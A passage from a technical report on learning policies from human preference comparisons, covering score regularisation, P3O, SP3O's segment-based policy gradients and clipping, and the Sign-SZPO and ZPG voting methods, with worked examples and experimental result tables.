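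Mohri and Zhong also compare regularising the scores with regularising the parameters. A penalty that pushes score gaps away from zero in either direction must peak at zero, so it can't be convex, and an optimiser may get stuck. A margin avoids this because the label determines which direction to push the gap. They argue that an $\ell_2$ penalty on the parameters can help indirectly, since training tends to move the parameters in the direction that separates the pairs most widely.

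An $\ell_2$ penalty also limits the size of the gap, as it did for summed rewards. Unlike a margin, it can limit displacement, because moving probability to a third answer requires changing the parameters. In the example, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\delta^2$ and $\mu = 0.1$, training stops when "No" has a probability of 0.18. With $\mu = 1$, "No" stays at 0.59, but the gap between the two log-ratios reaches only 0.4, so the model has learned little from the comparison.

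## Policy gradients estimated from segment comparisons

The methods described so far either fit a reward function to the comparisons or score each segment by how well the policy matches it. An algorithm can instead use comparisons to estimate whether a small change to the policy improves its value. It runs the policy, collects raters' comparisons of the resulting segments, moves the policy slightly in the direction they favour, and repeats. This requires no reward model, but it needs new comparisons throughout training, so it doesn't suit an offline dataset.

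### From reward differences to a policy gradient

A standard policy-gradient method makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (P3O; Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the reward of a second answer to the same prompt as the baseline. It makes the higher-reward answer more likely and the other less likely, in proportion to the difference in reward.

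DPO's gradient has the same direction, but P3O keeps sampling answers from a recent version of the policy, so an answer that gains probability soon appears in a comparison. As in DPO, a bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out, but it affects PPO, which learns a separate estimate of the average reward for each prompt.

In tests on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers over PPO's 57% of the time. P3O still got its rewards from a model trained on comparisons, whereas the method in *SP3O* uses the raters' judgements directly.

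### How SP3O turns comparisons into updates

SP3O extends P3O to segments of longer runs, in which the next state may be random. In each round, a *reference policy*, a copy of the current policy, produces several runs, and the algorithm cuts them into segments of $L$ steps. It draws pairs at random, weighting a segment that starts $k$ steps into a run by $\gamma^k$. Several raters compare each pair, and the log-odds of their answers estimate the difference $D$ between the two segments' judged values. If 41 of 50 raters prefer segment A, the estimate of $D$ is $\log(41/9) \approx 1.5$. If all 50 agree, the log-odds are infinite, so an implementation needs to cap them.

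The judged value of a segment is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the rater's estimate of what the reference policy will earn from the last step onwards.

Let $\rho_\sigma(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ gives to the actions in segment $\sigma$, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives them. SP3O estimates the difference in value between the new policy $\pi_t$ and the previous one as the average over all pairs of

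$$D\cdot\rho_{\sigma^1}(\pi_t)\cdot\rho_{\sigma^2}(\pi_{t-1}).$$

The ratios correct for the segments having come from the reference policy. The previous policy stays fixed during the update, so the change that raises this difference fastest also raises the new policy's value fastest.

In practice, the algorithm uses each pair in both orders. At the start of a round, the previous policy is the reference policy, so a pair contributes $D(\rho_A - \rho_B)$ in total. The calculations from here to the end of the next subsection's discussion of clipping are this report's own, based on the paper's formulas.

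Adding the same amount to both ratios leaves the pair's contribution unchanged, so a form of shift invariance remains. This invariance is less harmful here because a ratio can't fall below zero. Reducing clip B's probability to zero improves the score by at most $D$, whereas a score based on log-probabilities can keep improving as long as B's probability falls.

In the earlier one-step example, the preferred action is 1, the rejected action is 0 and the policy is a Gaussian centred on $x$. The reference policy is centred on 0.5.

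| Centre of policy $x$ | $\rho_A - \rho_B$ (higher is better) | CPL loss without λ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 1.313 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0001 |

CPL's loss keeps improving, but SP3O's estimate peaks at 1.27, and by 5 it is no better than if the policy had not changed.

### What clipping and the KL term penalise

SP3O limits how far the policy moves in each round by *clipping*, a method taken from PPO. It computes each pair's contribution twice, once with the true ratios and once with every step's ratio limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, and keeps the lower result. In the example, making B less likely stops improving the objective at $x = 0.69$, and making A more likely stops improving it at $x = 0.74$. The round therefore ends short of the preferred action, and raters see the new behaviour before the policy moves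 further. If an optimiser goes past $x = 1.26$, A's ratio drops below 1.2 again and the gradient moves the policy back.

Clipping also breaks the tie between policies that shift both ratios equally. Suppose $D = 1.5$ and both ratios fall from 1 to 0.7. The estimate loses the full 0.45 because A is less likely but gains only 0.30 because B is less likely, so it falls by 0.15. It falls by the same amount if both ratios rise to 1.3. Clipping depends on change from the reference policy, not on distance from the recorded behaviour. Unlike the down-weighting factor λ, it therefore penalises moving towards both segments as well as away from both, once the ratios leave the permitted range.

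The limit loosens quickly as segments get longer, because SP3O clips each step separately and then multiplies. A preferred segment can become about 2.5 times as likely before clipping takes full effect with 5 steps, 38 times with 20, and 9,100 times with 50. Clipping can also block a correction. If one action in a preferred two-step segment becomes twice as likely and the other half as likely, the clipped product is 0.96 and the true product is 1. The algorithm keeps the clipped value, which gives no gradient, so this pair does not raise the second action's probability again.

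Wu and colleagues also tested joint clipping, which limits only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both answers can become less likely together without reaching the limit. Joint clipping still gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than clipping each answer separately.

The other version of SP3O drops clipping and subtracts $\beta D_{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the estimate. As in language-model training, this term also penalises shifts towards actions that the comparisons don't contain, whereas λ doesn't penalise these shifts in states that only rejected segments visit.

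Neither clipping nor the KL term pulls the policy towards preferred segments, so a policy that stays at the reference incurs no penalty from either, however bad it is. If the algorithm replaces the reference policy every round, both regularisers limit how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. The offline method in *PAWS* is instead anchored to a fixed dataset, because it only reweights recorded segments and so gives no weight to behaviour outside them.

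On Ant and HalfCheetah, clipping worked better than either the KL term or no regulariser. On Swimmer, a jointed swimming robot, all three versions did about equally well.

### When segments can replace whole runs

*SP3O* includes a proof that segments give the same policy gradient as whole runs, up to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma^L)$. The proof requires that

- the reference policy equals the current policy, which holds only for the first update in each round
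- the algorithm samples segments with the discounted weights described above
- raters know the true value of continuing with the reference policy from the segment's last step.

The third condition matters most when early actions have late consequences. Suppose the robot arm grips the drawer handle firmly or loosely at step 1, and only a firm grip opens the drawer, which earns a reward of 1 at step 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a firm grip is worth $0.99^{49} \approx 0.61$ more. A 10-step segment that starts at step 1 contains no reward with either grip, but a rater who foresees the outcome adds the same $0.99^9 \cdot 0.99^{40} \approx 0.61$ to the value of the firm grip. Only about one in ten sampled segments contains the first step, and the theorem's factor, here 10.5, compensates for that.

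If the rater can't see how firm the grip is, the answers split evenly and the gradient for the grip is zero, however many comparisons the experimenter collects. Later segments show the drawer opening, but their ratios cover only the actions inside them, so the grip gets no credit. For the grip to get credit, its segment has to be long enough to show whether the drawer opens, or the rater has to predict it.

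Longer segments also mean fewer of them for the same viewing time. The paper bounds the error in the estimated value by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps that raters watch, $\nu$ is the largest error in their predictions and $1-\delta$ is the probability that the bound holds. The second term shrinks slowly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 96% of the prediction error remains with 5-step segments and 61% with 50-step ones.

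Differences in starting position do less harm than in DPPO, which attributed their effects to the recorded actions. An arm that starts next to the handle tends to win its comparisons whether it acts well or badly, so the resulting policy updates cancel over many pairs. Potential shaping changes a segment's judged value only by a function of its starting state, so its effect averages out in the same way.

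The scale of the rewards is lost too, because the implementation rescales the differences $D$ to a standard deviation of 1 at each training step. This does not change the direction of the update, but when all the sampled behaviour is about equally good, it amplifies differences that are mostly noise.

### SP3O's results and the number of answers

The robot experiments trained randomly initialised policies for 100 updates, with ten new runs per update. The baselines compared pairs of whole runs. P3O and online DPO used 45 pairs per update, and ZPG used 25. SP3O instead compared segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, with the same total number of steps as P3O. The experiments estimated the preference for each pair from 50 simulated answers.

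As the runs got longer, SP3O's average reward per step rose on Ant and Swimmer and stayed constant on HalfCheetah. ZPG got worse on all three robots, and online DPO got worse on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. On each robot, at least one of SP3O's three segment lengths beat every baseline at the longest horizon, over 100 random seeds. In a separate test on HalfCheetah with 4,000 seeds, the best segment length increased with the number of steps shown to the rater, as the error bound predicts.

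The test conditions favoured SP3O in two ways. First, the simulated rater calculated $\hat Q$ from the rewards that followed the segment, which a person watching the clip wouldn't see. Second, comparing segments takes more answers than comparing whole runs for the same viewing time. With runs of 1,000 steps, 45 pairs of whole runs become 900 pairs of 50-step segments or 9,000 pairs of 5-step segments. Over 100 updates with 50 answers per pair, the segments need 4.5 to 45 million answers, compared with 225,000 for whole runs. At three seconds each, 4.5 million answers would take 3,750 hours. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per robotics task. The SP3O paper acknowledges that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain.

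The second experiment trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. An automatic classifier compared single sentences for SP3O and whole continuations for the baselines. Both versions of SP3O beat online DPO, but at 64 tokens per continuation SP3O and P3O performed about equally. With 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity sooner than it had with 64 and the baselines took longer, but each method's trade-off between toxicity and KL divergence stayed similar. P3O used separate clipping here, which Wu and colleagues had found to be the weaker version.

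The language-model experiment departed from the theory. It replaced $D$ with +1 or −1, which discards how much better one sentence is than the other. It also kept the original model as the reference throughout, so the regularisers limited total drift from that model. Finally, it paired sentences written for different prompts. Wu and colleagues had warned against comparing across prompts, because a reward model trained within prompts leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. The toxicity classifier avoided this problem by giving every sentence an absolute score.

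### Voting on a perturbed policy

SP3O needs the Bradley-Terry model to convert a share of votes into a difference in value. The ZPG baseline, from *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024), also needs a model for this conversion, but it can use any known *link function* (the curve from value differences to choice probabilities). ZPG adds a small random change to the policy's parameters, estimates from comparisons how much the value changes, and moves the parameters in proportion to that estimate.

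Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, keep only the direction. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ and add $\mu v$ to the policy's parameters.
2. Run both policies to produce $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ whole runs in each batch. (Here $D$ is a batch size.)
3. Ask raters which batch in each pair has the higher average return.
4. Move the parameters by $\alpha v$ if the changed policy wins most of the votes, and by $-\alpha v$ otherwise.

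If 82% of raters prefer one run, we can conclude that it is better without knowing the link function, provided that the better run always wins more than half the votes. The size of the implied difference in return still depends on the link function. The algorithm therefore needs only a smooth, symmetric link function that increases with the difference in return.

For a network with 6,000 parameters, about the size used in the experiments, the average absolute cosine between the random direction $v$ and the true gradient is only about 0.01. The policy therefore improves through many steps that each point slightly uphill. Sign-SZPO has no clipping or KL term, and its steps are equally long whether the vote is 51 to 50 or unanimous. The step size limits how much the parameters change, but not how far the resulting actions move from anything raters preferred.

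The convergence theorem bounds the expected size of the gradient at a randomly chosen iteration by

$$\sqrt d\;\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon^*_D}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $H$ the length of a run, $T$ the number of iterations and $\sigma'(0)$ the slope of the link function at zero. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many batches. A small gradient means that no slight change to the policy helps much, so the policy may still be far from the best one. More iterations or votes also don't reduce the last term, which reflects cases where the better policy loses the vote.

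### When the better policy loses the vote

Zhang and Ying give an example with two policies. The first always earns 1. The second earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning nothing. The second policy is better because it earns $1+\varepsilon$ on average. But if raters always choose the run with the higher return, it wins $0.2 + 0.8\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, which is less than half when ε is below 0.375. At ε = 0.2, it earns 20% more on average but wins 36% of the time, so collecting more votes makes the wrong result more certain.

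Raising the gamble's prize from 5 to 50 wouldn't change any votes, even though it would raise the gamble's average value to 10. The errorless comparisons in the earlier drawer example, where the arm could yank or pull steadily, also didn't reflect how much better one outcome was than another.

Larger batches help because a batch's average return approaches the policy's true value, but people may be unable to judge the average of many runs. Less decisive raters can also help. With a logistic link the second policy starts winning at ε = 0.277, and with a suitable linear link it always wins in expectation. Having many raters vote on each pair reduces this benefit, because the majority decision is more decisive than any single rater's. ZPG avoids the problem in principle by recovering the size of each difference before averaging, but only if it assumes the right link.

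### Results with two kinds of rater

The main experiments compared one pair of whole runs, each up to 1,000 steps long, in each of 1,000 iterations. Each pair was judged by 101 simulated raters, for a total of 101,000 answers. Every method started from a policy cloned from 30 expert runs. The raters followed either a logistic or a linear link function, while ZPG, online DPO and the reward model always assumed a logistic one. The table shows average returns over 50 seeds.

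| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With linear raters, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to the wrong link function. But the linear raters were also less sensitive to small differences in return, by about a third on HalfCheetah and a fifth on Hopper. The evolution strategy, which keeps whichever policy raters prefer and assumes no link function, lost 415 points on Hopper, so noisier answers may explain part of ZPG's losses too.

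The reward-model baseline was also weak. It learned its reward only from runs of the initial cloned policy, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the policy improved.

In a small grid world with random transitions, Sign-SZPO nearly matched the best baselines when those baselines assumed the right link function. With linear raters, ZPG reached a similar final return but took longer.

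ZPG performed well here but poorly in the SP3O experiments, where it started from random policies and ran for only 100 updates. A method that follows random directions may need a good starting policy or many more iterations. Neither paper compares SP3O with Sign-SZPO.
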